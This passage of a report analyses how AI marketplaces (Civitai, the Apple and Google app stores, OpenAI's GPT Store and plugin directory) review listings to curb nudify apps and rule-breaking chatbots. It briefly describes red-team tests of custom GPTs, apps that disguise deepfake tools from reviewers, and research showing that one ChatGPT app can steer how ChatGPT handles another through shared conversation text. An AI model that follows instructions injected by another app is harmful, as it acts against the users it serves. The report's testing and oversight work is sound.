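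Even so, requests for non-celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one, and AI Forensics' decoys on Hugging Face also received few requests involving public figures. A ban on models of particular people does little to protect a woman whose classmate has one photo of her and a general image-editing tool. Even if the ban removed every model it covers, the number of victims could still rise.

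### How much could a few hosts achieve?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that a few developers and marketplaces supply most general tools. They identified ten popular families of open video models on Hugging Face and searched for each on Reddit, Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models. The family from the Chinese company Alibaba stood out.

| What Kamachee and colleagues counted | Alibaba's share of sexual results | Alibaba's share of other results |
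|---|---|---|
| Search results on six Reddit forums | 40% | 16% |
| Models on Civitai and the archive site | 62% | 41% |
| Videos on Civitai | 94% | 91% |

Alibaba's models produced almost as large a share of Civitai's ordinary videos as of its sexual ones (last row), so a marketplace that banned them would mostly inconvenience people doing nothing wrong. It could more reasonably remove variants adapted for sexual deepfakes.

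The counts are also indirect. Kamachee and colleagues assume that people make deepfakes with the same models they use for other sexual videos, and the number of search results is only a rough guide to how much a model is used. But Cui and colleagues reached a similar result by a quite different method. They used software to identify which model had made each video on the 4chan board, and attributed 66.5% of the videos to the same family.

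Kamachee and colleagues also argue that safeguards are still useful once dangerous models are available. They compare deepfakes to piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although determined people could still find free copies. The comparison is imperfect because people who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while there is no legal substitute for a fake nude of a classmate. But many people who make such images are teenagers, and many of those teenagers are probably casual users whom removal would deter.

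Their other example is Stability AI, which removed sexual images from the training data of its image model Stable Diffusion 2.0. Searches on Civitai for explicit terms found at least 179,345 images from the first generation of Stable Diffusion and only 128 from the second. Filtering clearly made the newer model less useful for pornography, but users could keep using the older one, which marketplaces continued to offer. Developers' precautions will accomplish more if marketplaces also stop distributing models made without them.

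A few large marketplaces could therefore make casual abuse considerably harder, especially if they checked models before listing them. Cui and colleagues recommend such checks over deleting models later, because nearly all the models on the archive site had first appeared on Civitai or Hugging Face. If those two had refused them, some uploaders would have gone straight to another site, but they would have reached fewer people.

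### Should payment companies decide?

Pressure from payment companies was poorly targeted for protecting people from deepfakes. Their January 2025 demand concerned all sexual content, including drawings of imaginary adults. The rules Civitai adopted in April to satisfy them banned hypnosis and diapers outright but left models of real women available for download. Rules designed to protect the people depicted would have removed those models and largely allowed the content that Civitai banned.

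Civitai also had no obvious way to appeal the payment processor's decision. The processor, which Civitai did not publicly name, left a day earlier than planned, even after the site had changed its rules. Civitai could only look for another payment company, whereas uploaders who disagree with Civitai have been able to appeal through a form on the site since October 2026.

Payment companies also use this power against people who harm nobody. Comics Beat's *Itch.io delists, removes explicit comics, zines, games* reports that Itch.io, a marketplace for independent games, removed or hid adult works under pressure from payment companies. These companies consider adult content a high risk for fraud and disputed charges, and campaigners against pornography also press them to act. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non Consensual Porn* cites a trade association's survey in which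 nearly a quarter of adult workers and businesses said that Stripe had banned them. Meanwhile, Stripe was processing payments for AI pornography sites. This harmed adult performers twice, since 14 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models on Civitai depicted them.

Pressure from payment companies can also make a site harder to regulate later. Civitai responded by planning software that would let anyone run their own version of the site with their own rules, so that no payment company or government could shut it down. If the plan succeeds, there could be many small hosts that don't need card payments.

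The best defense of the payment companies' intervention is that nothing else had worked. Reporters had documented the abuse for eighteen months, a computing supplier had stopped serving Civitai, and the site's own ban on bounties for real people had failed. Models of real people kept multiplying until the site's income was at risk, and Civitai then removed them within days. The women depicted were better off with the payment companies stepping in, even though those companies were unaccountable, because accountable institutions had not acted.

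That defends what payment companies did in this case more than how they did it. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* distinguishes Civitai from most adult games because people actively used Civitai's models to cause harm. A payment company could write that distinction into its rules by refusing to serve sites that offer models of real people without their consent, while still allowing lawful adult content. It could also give sites a fixed period to comply and a way to contest its decision.

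Even well-designed payment rules would not help much with other dangerous models. Card companies have long worried about pornography and fraud, but they have little reason to check whether a language model can write malware. Many of the models that worry security researchers are also free to download, so card companies have no payment to refuse.

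## Apple and Google: app store review of AI apps

Apple and Google review every app before they list it, whereas Hugging Face mostly waits for complaints. Apple and Google also know who each developer is and handle many of the payments. Even so, in 2026 researchers repeatedly found dozens of apps in both stores that could digitally undress the person in a photo. Most of these apps looked like ordinary photo or video editors, which helps explain how they passed review.

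### From submission to removal

A developer first opens an account, which costs $99 a year with Apple or $25 once with Google, and proves their identity. They then submit the app with a description, screenshots and any login details a reviewer needs. They also answer questions about sex, violence and other sensitive content in the app, and these answers largely determine its age rating.

Software checks each submitted app for malware and forbidden functions. A human reviewer may also try the app and compare it with the store's rules. If the store rejects the app, it tells the developer which rule the app broke, and the developer can fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal. Updates go through review too. If the store later learns that an app breaks the rules, it can remove the listing or close the developer's account.

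Apple rejected more than 2 million submissions in 2025, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). It processed 9.1 million submissions and rejected 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates, according to IBTimes India's *Apple blocked over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent App Store transactions*. That is a rejection rate of about 22%. The same app can be rejected several times before it passes, so Apple probably kept out far fewer than 2 million apps permanently. Google publishes a different count, saying it stopped 2.36 million rule-breaking apps from appearing on Google Play in 2024.

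Apple said in 2021 that it had more than 500 reviewers. If it still has about 500, each handles roughly 80 submissions per working day, or one every six minutes. Many submissions are minor updates that need less time, but a reviewer checking a new photo editor still can't test much of what its AI model can generate.

Apple's headline figures mostly concern fraud, such as stolen credit cards and fake customer accounts, which harms Apple and its customers more than bystanders.

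### The rules on AI apps

Google Play bans apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even if the developer calls them pranks. It also requires developers of generative AI apps to prevent their apps from producing prohibited material, so a developer can break the rules by leaving out a filter, even without advertising an abusive use.

On 16 October 2026, Apple explicitly banned apps that generate non-consensual intimate imagery and tightened its rules against hidden features. It had previously relied on broader rules against "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and content that is "just plain creepy". Tamindir's *Apple ve Google'ı Kandıran Deepfake Uygulama Ağı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026) reports that a new rule, 2.5.19, covers apps that conceal their purpose during review and change after approval. Apple can expel the developers of such apps from its developer programme.

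In November 2025, Apple began requiring apps to get a user's permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. Eleven months later, it added an explicit rule protecting people in other users' photos, though it had already been able to remove offending apps under its general rules and had sometimes done so.

### Three tests in one year

The best evidence on how well the stores enforce these rules comes from three tests that the Tech Transparency Project published in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) describes the project as the research arm of the non-profit Campaign for Accountability. In each test, the project's staff searched both stores and gave the apps AI-generated pictures of fictional women. They asked image and video generators to undress the women, and face-swap apps to put their faces on naked bodies.

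| Published | Apple apps that met the project's definition | Google apps that met it | Apple's removals | Google's removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 47 | 55 | 28 (27 by the project's count) | 31 |
| 15 April | 18 of 46 tested | 20 of 49 tested | 15 | 7 |
| 19 October | 24 on an account with parental controls | 51 on an account with parental controls | 25 by 28 September | 6 by 28 September |

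The January figures come from the Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*. The project found 64 distinct apps, 38 of which were in both stores. Both companies asked for the list, and Google removed 31 apps within hours of saying it had suspended several. Apple also warned other developers that it might remove their apps. It later restored two apps after their developers submitted changed versions, according to Arora's *AI “Nudify” apps are still slipping through Google and Apple’s app stores* (2026).

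Some developers fixed the problem quickly once they heard about it. A Polish company whose dress-up app had shown a woman naked released an Android version with stronger filters the same day it replied to the project. The iPhone version took longer. In follow-up tests, three of the apps from January no longer made nude pictures, though they still put women in bikinis.

The Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* describes the April test, which examined the stores' search results. Project staff entered seven search terms in each store and tried the top ten apps for each term. About 40% of the apps they tried in each store could undress a woman or show her in very little clothing. In three of the Apple searches, the first result was an advertisement for such an app. Google displayed a row of sponsored apps that included openly pornographic ones. Apple's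 autocomplete suggestions led staff to nine more apps, and Google's to two.

Promoting these apps is harder to excuse than a mistake in review, because Apple and Google run the stores' search engines and sell the advertisements. They could have stopped the promotion without deciding whether to ban the apps. By October, both companies had blocked searches for several of the most explicit terms.

### Accounts for 13-year-olds

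For the third test, the Tech Transparency Project set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two with Apple and two with Google, and turned on parental controls for one account at each company. Together, the accounts could reach 135 apps that met the project's definition, according to its *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026).

Parental controls did not reliably block nudify apps. Digital Trends' *Think parental controls keep kids away from nudify apps?* (2026) reports that the Google account with controls could reach 51 of the apps, while the one without them could reach 47. Google's controls hid apps with adult ratings but not those that developers had mislabelled as suitable for children. The project tested only the first 15 results for each search, so hiding the adult-rated apps probably moved some mislabelled ones into those results.

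Age ratings in both stores depend on what developers report, though an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings on Google Play. Apple applies stricter checks to its Kids category, from which it rejected more than 5,000 apps in 2025, according to IT Brief New Zealand. An app can be rated for young children without being in that category. One app rated for ages four and up could generate nude images. Its developer later submitted a version rated 18+ and added checks.

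Not all of the 135 apps could produce nudity, because the project also counted apps that could put a person in a bikini or lingerie, which Apple does not regard as nudification. An Apple spokesman said that the list included mainstream editing apps with legitimate uses, some of which could not create nude images, according to IBTimes UK's *AI 'Nudify' Apps Downloaded by Accounts Posing as 13-Year-Olds Despite Safeguards* (2026). Apple's objection to the count is reasonable, but a fake bikini picture of a classmate can still be humiliating, and Google's own rules mention people who are "minimally clothed".

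The apps that Apple and Google had removed by 28 September all still worked on the project's phones. A store can delete an app's listing, but the copy on a phone keeps working as long as the developer's server responds to it. One mother told The Guardian that her paid subscription to an app had continued after Apple removed the app. If a subscription runs through a store's payment system, the store could at least stop renewing it.

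The three tests used different search terms and counted different things, so they can't be compared to tell whether the problem grew or shrank during the year. But they show that Apple and Google kept relying on outsiders to find these apps. Apple once removed three apps only after 404 Media sent it links to them. Apple and Google removed 43 apps that Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, had flagged by June 2026. In August, a month after San Francisco's city attorney wrote to both companies about 13 apps, Apple removed two more that researchers had linked to advertisements on Meta's platforms, according to iGeeksBlog's *Apple pulls an AI “nudify” app after Meta ran ads for it*.

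By late September, Apple and Google had removed 31 of the apps listed in the project's October report, before the project asked Apple for comment in mid-October. The stores may have found these apps through their own checks or through someone else's complaint.

### How much the stores earn from these apps

The Tech Transparency Project suggests that the stores may have been less vigilant because they take a commission of up to 30% on subscriptions and other purchases. The January apps had earned $117 million over their lifetimes, according to the analytics company AppMagic. The stores' combined share was at most about $35 million, and probably less, since both companies charge many small developers 15%. That seems too little to explain much about either company's behaviour, given that Apple alone had revenue of about $416 billion in its 2025 financial year.

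The 135 apps in October had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue, or about $29 million per app, compared with $1.8 million per app in January. The project had added ordinary phrases for photo and video editing to its search terms, so popular general-purpose editors probably account for most of the difference. The $3.9 billion includes everything customers paid for in these apps, such as removing a background or animating a family photo. By comparison, Indicator estimated in July 2025 that the whole nudification business might be worth up to $36 million a year.

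The larger figure may still help explain the stores' caution. Removing a small nudify app costs a store almost nothing, but commissions on $3.9 billion could reach $1.17 billion. A store that banned or delayed all AI image editors would risk that income and annoy many harmless customers. Requiring those apps to have a working nudity filter would risk much less of it.

### What reviewers can't see

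Many AI apps run their model on the developer's server, so a store's reviewer can inspect the app's file but not the model. The reviewer can only test the model with some requests, and a model that refuses those may still accept requests from later users.

The developer may not know what the model will do either. In April, the Tech Transparency Project tested a Tokyo developer's app that relied on xAI's model Grok, and it produced a topless picture when asked. The developer said he'd had "no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content" and tightened the settings. Grok's own app refused similar requests at the time, so testing a model in one app does not establish how it will behave in another.

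Many of these apps have a legitimate main purpose. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) collected 420 face-swap apps from the two stores and tested the 155 that let users combine any two pictures. They tried to put four AI-generated faces onto AI-generated nude bodies, using images of light- and dark-skinned men and women, and did not try to trick the apps. All four attempts succeeded in 109 apps (70%), while 16 apps blocked some attempts and 30 blocked all of them.

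None of the apps' store descriptions mentioned nudification, so a reviewer relying on them would have missed every app. More popular apps were no safer than less popular ones. The lawyer for one very popular app told the Tech Transparency Project that Google had investigated the app after the January report and found it fully compliant. Daffalla and colleagues got the same app to complete one of the four nude swaps, though they may have tested an earlier version.

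A single test picture is also not enough. Of the 16 apps with partly working filters, eight failed only on pictures of people with dark skin. A reviewer who tried one picture of a light-skinned woman would have judged all eight safe.

The stores could run this kind of test themselves. At half an hour per app, one person could check all 420 apps in a little over five weeks, and two people could repeat the tests every month. Testing Hugging Face's 3 million models every month at the same rate would take thousands of people. For face swaps, at least, the time needed for testing is a poor explanation for the lack of filters.

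All four swaps succeeded in 80% of the Apple apps but only 59% of the Google ones, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that the reason could be Google's more specific rule, which requires AI apps to block prohibited content. However, the apps in the two stores mostly come from different developers, and individual apps can be stricter on iPhones. In January, the iPhone version of one video app blocked a request to undress a woman, but the Android version fulfilled it.

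### The apps that changed after approval

Some developers deceive reviewers. On 2 November 2026, Wired published an investigation, based on research by AI Forensics, into a network of more than 400 apps and websites. The apps looked like pet-photo editors, language tutors or workout coaches, according to IBTimes Australia's *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools*. For some users, they loaded a hidden web page that made sexual deepfakes, including scenes of violence. The content shown could depend on the user's location, language and phone identifier.

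People who installed an app directly from the store got the harmless version, while those who came from an advertisement for deepfakes on Facebook or Instagram could get the hidden one. A reviewer could therefore have tried every button and found nothing wrong. Apple said that the apps had followed its rules during review and that the developers had later changed the website that supplied the apps' content. Since the apps' files stayed the same, the developers had no update to submit.

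Of the more than 400 nudify apps and websites, 27 were available on Google Play in September and 21 on the App Store, according to Tamindir. The 27 on Google Play had about 352,000 downloads, and 20 of them were rated suitable for small children. Google had removed most of the apps from its store before Wired contacted it, and Apple removed 19 afterwards. Some reports give the impression that all 400 were in the stores. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026), for example, describes over 400 apps and websites on the two stores.

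Apple catches many apps that change after approval. In 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 for using bait-and-switch tactics in financial fraud, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple's App Store released its annual report*. But fraud victims complain when they notice the missing money, while people who tap an advertisement for deepfakes are unlikely to report the tool, because they were looking for it.

Apple's new rule increases the penalty for deceiving reviewers but won't help much unless the company also finds the deceptive apps. AI Forensics found this network by following the links in deepfake advertisements, more than 84,000 of which ran on Meta's platforms in 2026. Apple and Google could do the same. The method isn't new, since 404 Media's *Apple’s Huge “Dual Use” Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away* described finding a suspicious face-swap app through a Reddit advertisement in 2024.

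### Grok and the treatment of large developers

In January 2026, users of the social network X were openly asking Grok to put women, and in some cases children, in bikinis or underwear. Daffalla and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok produced 6,700 such images an hour at the peak. Three Democratic US senators and a coalition of women's and advocacy groups called on Apple and Google to remove both the X app and the separate Grok app from their stores.

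By the end of the month, Apple and Google had removed dozens of the smaller apps on the Tech Transparency Project's list, but X and Grok were still in both stores. X had first limited image generation to paying subscribers and later promised to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. In April, the project found that Grok's iPhone and Android apps refused requests to undress women.

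X made these changes while regulators in Britain, the European Union and California were investigating. The stores left the apps up but may also have pressed X in private. Small developers sometimes got a chance to fix their apps too, as Apple's warnings in January show, but they were much more likely to lose their listings first.

There are decent reasons for treating X differently from a nudify app. Millions of people use X for news and conversation, and a store can't switch off one feature on xAI's servers. It can only pressure the company by refusing updates or removing the whole app. Apple also had the milder option of changing its search results, but it seems not to have done so at first. In January, Grok was the first ordinary result when project staff searched the App Store for "nudify".

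Commercial rivalry made the decision more awkward. Google's Gemini competes directly with Grok. Apple had built ChatGPT into the iPhone, and in August 2025 xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging among other things that Apple's store rankings favoured ChatGPT. If either company had banned Grok, xAI could have accused it of using safety as an excuse to hurt a competitor.

### Safety as a reason for controlling the store

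Other developers have made that accusation for years. In most countries, people can install ordinary iPhone apps only from Apple's store, so developers have to accept its rules and commission. Apple argues that central review protects customers and that the commission helps pay for it. Critics argue that Apple uses safety as an excuse to keep out rival stores. Apple reported blocking 2.9 million attempts in one month to install or open apps from outside its own store and other approved marketplaces. Some of those apps were surely dangerous, but the figure doesn't establish that Apple's motive is safety, because a company with a purely commercial motive would also block them.

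In *Epic Games v. Apple*, a case brought by the maker of the video game Fortnite, American courts accepted part of each argument. The trial judge found in 2021 that Apple's control over distribution improved security, and an appeals court agreed in 2023 that security was a legitimate reason for that control. But the judge thought Apple could achieve similar security in other ways. The evidence included a message in which the head of Apple's fraud-detection unit compared app review to bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight.

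The strongest evidence that Apple has used safety language for commercial ends came later in the same case. The judge had ordered Apple to let developers link to payment pages outside the store. In April 2025, she held the company in contempt for evading her order, partly by showing users a full-page warning before they followed such a link. An employee drafting the warning had recommended the words "external website" because they sounded scary and executives would love them.

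Google lost a similar case to Epic in December 2023, when a jury found that it had an illegal monopoly over the distribution of Android apps. The judge then ordered Google to carry rival stores on Google Play. He let Google screen them for safety but said that, if challenged, it must prove its requirements were "strictly necessary and narrowly tailored". Epic and Google proposed a settlement in November 2025, but the judge's test is still a sensible way to tell a safety rule from a commercial one. Requiring face-swap apps to reject nude pictures would probably pass the test, while requiring apps to use the store's payment system would be much harder to justify.

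Apple's best argument for its app review comes from the European Union, where the law has required it to allow other app stores since 2024. Apple still checks the apps in those stores for malware and fraud, but it can't apply its full content rules. In February 2025, a pornography app became available for European iPhones through one of these stores, and Apple said it was deeply concerned about the risk to children.

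The dispute now extends to apps distributed outside any large store. In August 2025, Google announced that Android developers would have to verify their identity even if they distributed their apps independently. This would help victims of a nudify app find its developer. F-Droid, an independent store for open-source apps, objected that the plan would give Google control over software that people chose to get elsewhere.

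The 2026 tests weaken Apple's case for exclusive control, at least for AI apps. Android phones allow other stores, yet Google Play did about as well as the App Store in April's search test and better in the face-swap audit. But these tests covered only the two official stores. An independent store might attract users by accepting the apps that Apple and Google reject, as some model hosts have done. More competition between stores could lower the fees developers pay but leave bystanders worse off, unless every store had to follow the same rules on intimate images.

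## OpenAI's GPT Store: review by a model developer

OpenAI had trained the model behind every listing in its GPT Store and ran it on its own machines, whereas Apple and Google usually can't inspect the model behind an AI app. OpenAI could therefore prevent harm either by training the model to refuse a request or by keeping a listing out of the store.

### How a custom GPT works

A custom GPT is ChatGPT with additions chosen by a builder, who needs no programming skill. The main addition is a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation, such as to act as a maths tutor. The builder can also upload reference files and connect the GPT to outside services through "actions". These additions don't change the model's weights, so a custom GPT starts with the same abilities and refusal training as ordinary ChatGPT, although its instructions can make refusals more or less likely.

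Users never receive a model file, because GPTs run on models that OpenAI hosts. When OpenAI withdraws an old model, it switches the GPTs that use it to a similar current one, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. OpenAI can therefore improve how every listing refuses harmful requests at once. But the switch also makes earlier reviews less reliable, because a GPT that behaved well with one model may behave differently with the next.

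OpenAI also handles every conversation, while builders can't read their users' chats. OpenAI sees less when a GPT uses an outside service, because part of what the user types may go to that service, and OpenAI does not audit what happens to it there.

### The store opens

The GPT Store opened on 10 January 2024, two months after OpenAI introduced custom GPTs. Users had already made more than 3 million, though many were private. To list one, a builder had to make it public and verify a name or website. OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* promised a new review system with "both human and automated review" but didn't specify how much of the reviewing people would do. Users could also report GPTs that broke the rules.

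OpenAI's rules banned GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship". Within two days the store had several, including one named "Your AI Girlfriend", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI struggles to keep virtual romance in check*. *OpenAI Launches GPT Store for Custom ChatGPT Apps* quotes a post from opening day in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that "everything is waifus" would probably dominate the store. A waifu is a fictional character whom a fan treats as a romantic partner.

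*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found that a search for "girlfriend" still returned such GPTs. It argues that banning words achieves little because builders switch to synonyms. Determined builders may do so, but these builders had put the banned purpose in the title, where a simple word filter could have caught it.

The automated check also wrongly blocked GPTs. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Literally every new GPT or update I make false flagged*, a builder complained that it blocked all his new GPTs as sexual content, including one he had made only to test the check. One person's account doesn't establish how common the problem was.

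OpenAI enforced its privacy rules loosely too. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 4,592 actions and found some that collected passwords, which OpenAI prohibited. Only 5.8% of the actions clearly disclosed what they collected. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) checked the privacy policies that OpenAI requires for outside services. Of 109 services, 92 had a working link to a policy, and one builder had left in a placeholder address. OpenAI apparently did not even check for dead links, which software can detect in seconds.

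### Testing 782 custom GPTs

*Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) is the best large test of whether listed GPTs follow the store's rules. *Unsafe by design* tested many more GPTs (14,904), but for resistance to deliberate attacks.

Rodriguez and colleagues searched the store for words connected with romance, computer security and academic work. They collected 821 GPTs and managed to test 782 of them. For each one, OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote five direct requests that suited the GPT's description and invited it to break a rule. GPT-4o then judged the answers against a more detailed version of that rule. A GPT was counted as breaking the rule if at least one of its five answers did, which was the case for 459 GPTs (58.7%).

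| Type of GPT | OpenAI's rule | Share in breach | Typical breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic | No GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship | 98.0% | Acting as the user's partner |
| Academic | No academic dishonesty | About two-thirds | Writing a complete essay or assignment |
| Cybersecurity | No compromising other people's privacy | 7.4% | Giving technical help when the request left its purpose unclear |

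The 58.7% depends heavily on the choice of search words. It isn't an estimate for the whole store, although headlines such as the OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* (2026) implied that it was. A sample with more cybersecurity GPTs would have produced a much lower figure.

GPT-4o's judging seems fairly reliable, as its judgments matched a human annotator's on 39 of 40 answers. But if it wrongly flagged one in 40 harmless answers, a GPT that gave five harmless answers would have a 12% chance of failing. The actual rate of wrong flags was probably lower, at least for cybersecurity, where only 7.4% of GPTs failed for any reason.

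A larger problem is that the researchers interpreted OpenAI's rule on romance too broadly. The rule concerns what a GPT is for, but their version also forbids romantic role-play and sustained affectionate language. Their search words included "relationship", so the sample may contain GPTs that give dating advice but played along when asked to act as a partner. Such a GPT fails the test without being "dedicated" to companionship. The 98% figure therefore probably overstates how many of these GPTs broke OpenAI's own rule, though many plainly did.

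The researchers had also planned to use indirect requests, such as ones set in a story. They left these out of the main test because three of the researchers, judging the answers independently, agreed little more often than chance would predict. OpenAI's reviewers presumably face the same difficulty. Direct requests can also give inconsistent results. Whether one cybersecurity GPT would help with monitoring tools depended on what the request said about consent, so a reviewer who tried only one wording could easily have reached the wrong verdict.

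### How much came from the base model

Rodriguez and colleagues sent the same requests to ordinary ChatGPT to find out whether the builders were to blame for the failures. They managed this for 688 of the GPTs, 382 of which had failed the original test. Ordinary ChatGPT, running GPT-4, also failed in 348 of those 382 cases (91%). It failed in another 14 cases where the custom GPT had passed.

The custom GPTs failed 55.5% of these tests and ordinary ChatGPT failed 52.6%, so customisation added only about three percentage points. The results for GPT-4o were almost identical. Repeating the test would have changed some answers by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a split of 34 against 14. Customisation did make some GPTs worse. Several romantic GPTs had elaborate personas or advertised similar chatbots on other sites, which ordinary ChatGPT did not do.

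Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that OpenAI should make its base models comply with its policies before letting people customise them. That makes sense for academic work. A popular GPT that claimed only to search and summarise documents wrote a whole university essay on request. Removing it would not have stopped students from cheating, because ordinary ChatGPT would have written the essay too. By contrast, when Civitai removed models of real people, users had to look for another site.

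The argument works less well for romance. An adult who asks ChatGPT for one love scene is in a different position from a lonely teenager who talks every day to a GPT that claims to be his girlfriend. OpenAI can reasonably allow love scenes and ban girlfriend GPTs, but only a review of listings can enforce that distinction. The store's review failed by allowing these GPTs, even if the base model gives similar answers to the same five requests.

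Cybersecurity had the lowest failure rate, probably because of the model's training. The people at risk from a hacking GPT are mostly bystanders, yet OpenAI's marketplace protected them better than it enforced its rules on romance and homework. On Hugging Face, by contrast, bystanders got less protection than users. A model developer pays to train refusals once, and they apply to every listing as well as to its main product. It also has a stronger reason to train them, since the public would blame OpenAI for an attack planned with ChatGPT whether or not a custom GPT was involved.

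Rodriguez and colleagues first published these tests in February 2025, and OpenAI's current models may refuse more or less often than GPT-4 did. The finding that a custom GPT mostly behaves like its base model is likely to stay accurate longer than the percentages.

### OpenAI's response

The researchers emailed OpenAI their evidence. Five days later the company expressed interest and asked them to report each GPT separately through a public form. The researchers considered this unfeasible for so many GPTs. Two weeks later, seven of the GPTs they had reported were gone from the store, or 1.5% if the email covered all 459. The seven included GPTs for simulated romance, academic cheating, malicious hacking and sexual guidance for teenagers.

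Cost is a weak justification for such limited review. The researchers spent $10.06 in total, or about 1.3 cents per GPT, on writing the test requests and judging the answers. At that rate, testing all 3 million GPTs that existed when the store opened would cost about $39,000, plus the computing needed to run them. Five minutes of human review for each would cost about $3.75 million, based on the researchers' estimate of British wages. OpenAI could have tested every GPT this way and had human reviewers check only those that failed.

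Outsiders can't easily find bad listings for OpenAI. The store limited paying users to 50 messages every three hours, so sending 3,910 requests from one account would take nearly ten days. The researchers also acknowledge that automating their requests broke OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI could at least permit such testing if it relies on outsiders to find bad listings.

### Stricter review for apps and plugins

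In October 2025, OpenAI launched a different kind of product, apps that other companies run inside ChatGPT. Users can order groceries or search for a flat with them. On 17 December, OpenAI opened the app directory to outside developers, and it reviews apps before listing them (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025).

The directory now lists plugins, which ChatGPT shares with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A plugin can contain a connection to a company's server, skills like those on ClawHub, or both. Gizmodo's *OpenAI pissed off developers by phasing out plugins* describes an earlier product, also called plugins, that OpenAI phased out in favour of GPTs.

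The plugin review is much more detailed than anything OpenAI described for GPTs. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, developers first verify their identity or business, then upload the plugin. Software checks its description and skills. If the plugin connects to a server, developers prove they control the web address, and OpenAI scans the tools the server offers. Developers also supply a video, five examples of requests the plugin should fulfil and three it should not. OpenAI's review team can then try the plugin, using a test account if it requires a login. A rejected developer gets the reason by email and can appeal by replying.

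OpenAI rescans connected servers every day. Changes to a tool can go live after automated checks, without another human review. If a scan flags a change, ChatGPT keeps using the description OpenAI approved earlier, and new tools stay unavailable until they pass. These checks should catch a developer who openly adds a forbidden function, but they may miss one who changes what the server does and leaves the description alone, much as the developers of the disguised deepfake apps changed the website behind the apps after Apple's review.

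Reviewing plugins one at a time can also miss problems that arise when people use them together. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) describes how one app can influence what ChatGPT does with another, because both add text to the same conversation. OpenAI has to fix this in ChatGPT itself, and it had not done so when the researchers published.

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require plugins to suit users aged 13 to 17 and to collect only the data they need. They ban the collection of passwords, health records and government identity numbers. They also ban plugins from selling many things, including weapons, stalking software and pornography. OpenAI may remove a plugin after approving it. Nobody appears to have tested plugins' compliance on the scale of the GPT study, so it is unclear whether the stricter procedure works better.

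### The end of custom GPTs

OpenAI plans to retire most custom GPTs on 11 December 2026. Some business and government workspaces have until 11 February 2027. People with personal accounts can no longer create GPTs, though they can use existing ones until the retirement date. Builders can convert their GPTs into plugins if OpenAI has enabled the option for their account.

A converted GPT doesn't automatically enter the directory. Its builder can submit it for review, but OpenAI has warned that it won't accept every submission. The builder can instead download the plugin as a ZIP file and send it to other people, who add it to ChatGPT themselves, according to enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026). People could therefore still share a girlfriend GPT that OpenAI rejected from the directory. Sharing the file would bypass the review of listings, but the model's refusals would still apply because it would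 still run on OpenAI's machines.

### A full catalogue or a careful one

Builders couldn't charge for their GPTs, so OpenAI collected no commission and earned little directly from any single one. Removing one would have cost it almost nothing. In Hua and Spier's model, a modest threat to its reputation is enough to make a platform in that position start auditing.

But OpenAI wanted a large and lively store. It first opened the store only to paying customers, so a good selection of GPTs helped sell subscriptions. It also planned to pay American builders according to how much people used their GPTs. Companion chatbots, which the rules banned, can keep people talking for hours, so the plan would have rewarded their builders unless reviewers removed the chatbots first.

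OpenAI has more to lose from weak review of plugins. A bad plugin could leak a customer's private messages or place an order the customer didn't want, and the customer would blame ChatGPT. The companies that supply plugins might also leave. The economic argument predicts stricter review when a marketplace's own users are at risk.

Review may also have kept the catalogue small. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) counted just over 300 apps in March 2026, six months after the launch, and reported complaints from developers. Another cause was that some companies were reluctant to let ChatGPT users do much through their apps. An app also takes far more work to build than a custom GPT, so there was little reason to expect millions of them.

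Some of the rules that annoy developers have little to do with safety. OpenAI doesn't let plugins sell subscriptions or other digital goods, and it wants them to offer something its products don't already do. Unlike the rule against collecting passwords, this last requirement mainly protects OpenAI rather than users. Developers who suspect Apple of using safety to shield its business have similar grounds to suspect OpenAI, which could respond by publishing how many plugins it rejects under each rule.

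## Amazon, Microsoft and Google: curated model catalogues for business customers

Amazon's cloud catalogue is Bedrock, Microsoft's is Foundry and Google's is Model Garden. Business customers could often buy the same model directly from its developer. According to SemiAnalysis, Bedrock offers customers many models on a single bill, along with Amazon's security and compliance arrangements.

Business customers pay partly for assurance, so a cloud company has more reason than an open host to check the models it lists. Microsoft tests some models and publishes unflattering results, but it still sells the models that do badly and has not tested most of its catalogue.

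### How a model gets into a catalogue

Unlike Hugging Face, these catalogues don't let the public upload models. The cloud company usually makes an agreement with a developer before adding the developer's models. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, says it runs each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot access. Microsoft also lists hundreds of models from Hugging Face, and customers can ask it to add others.

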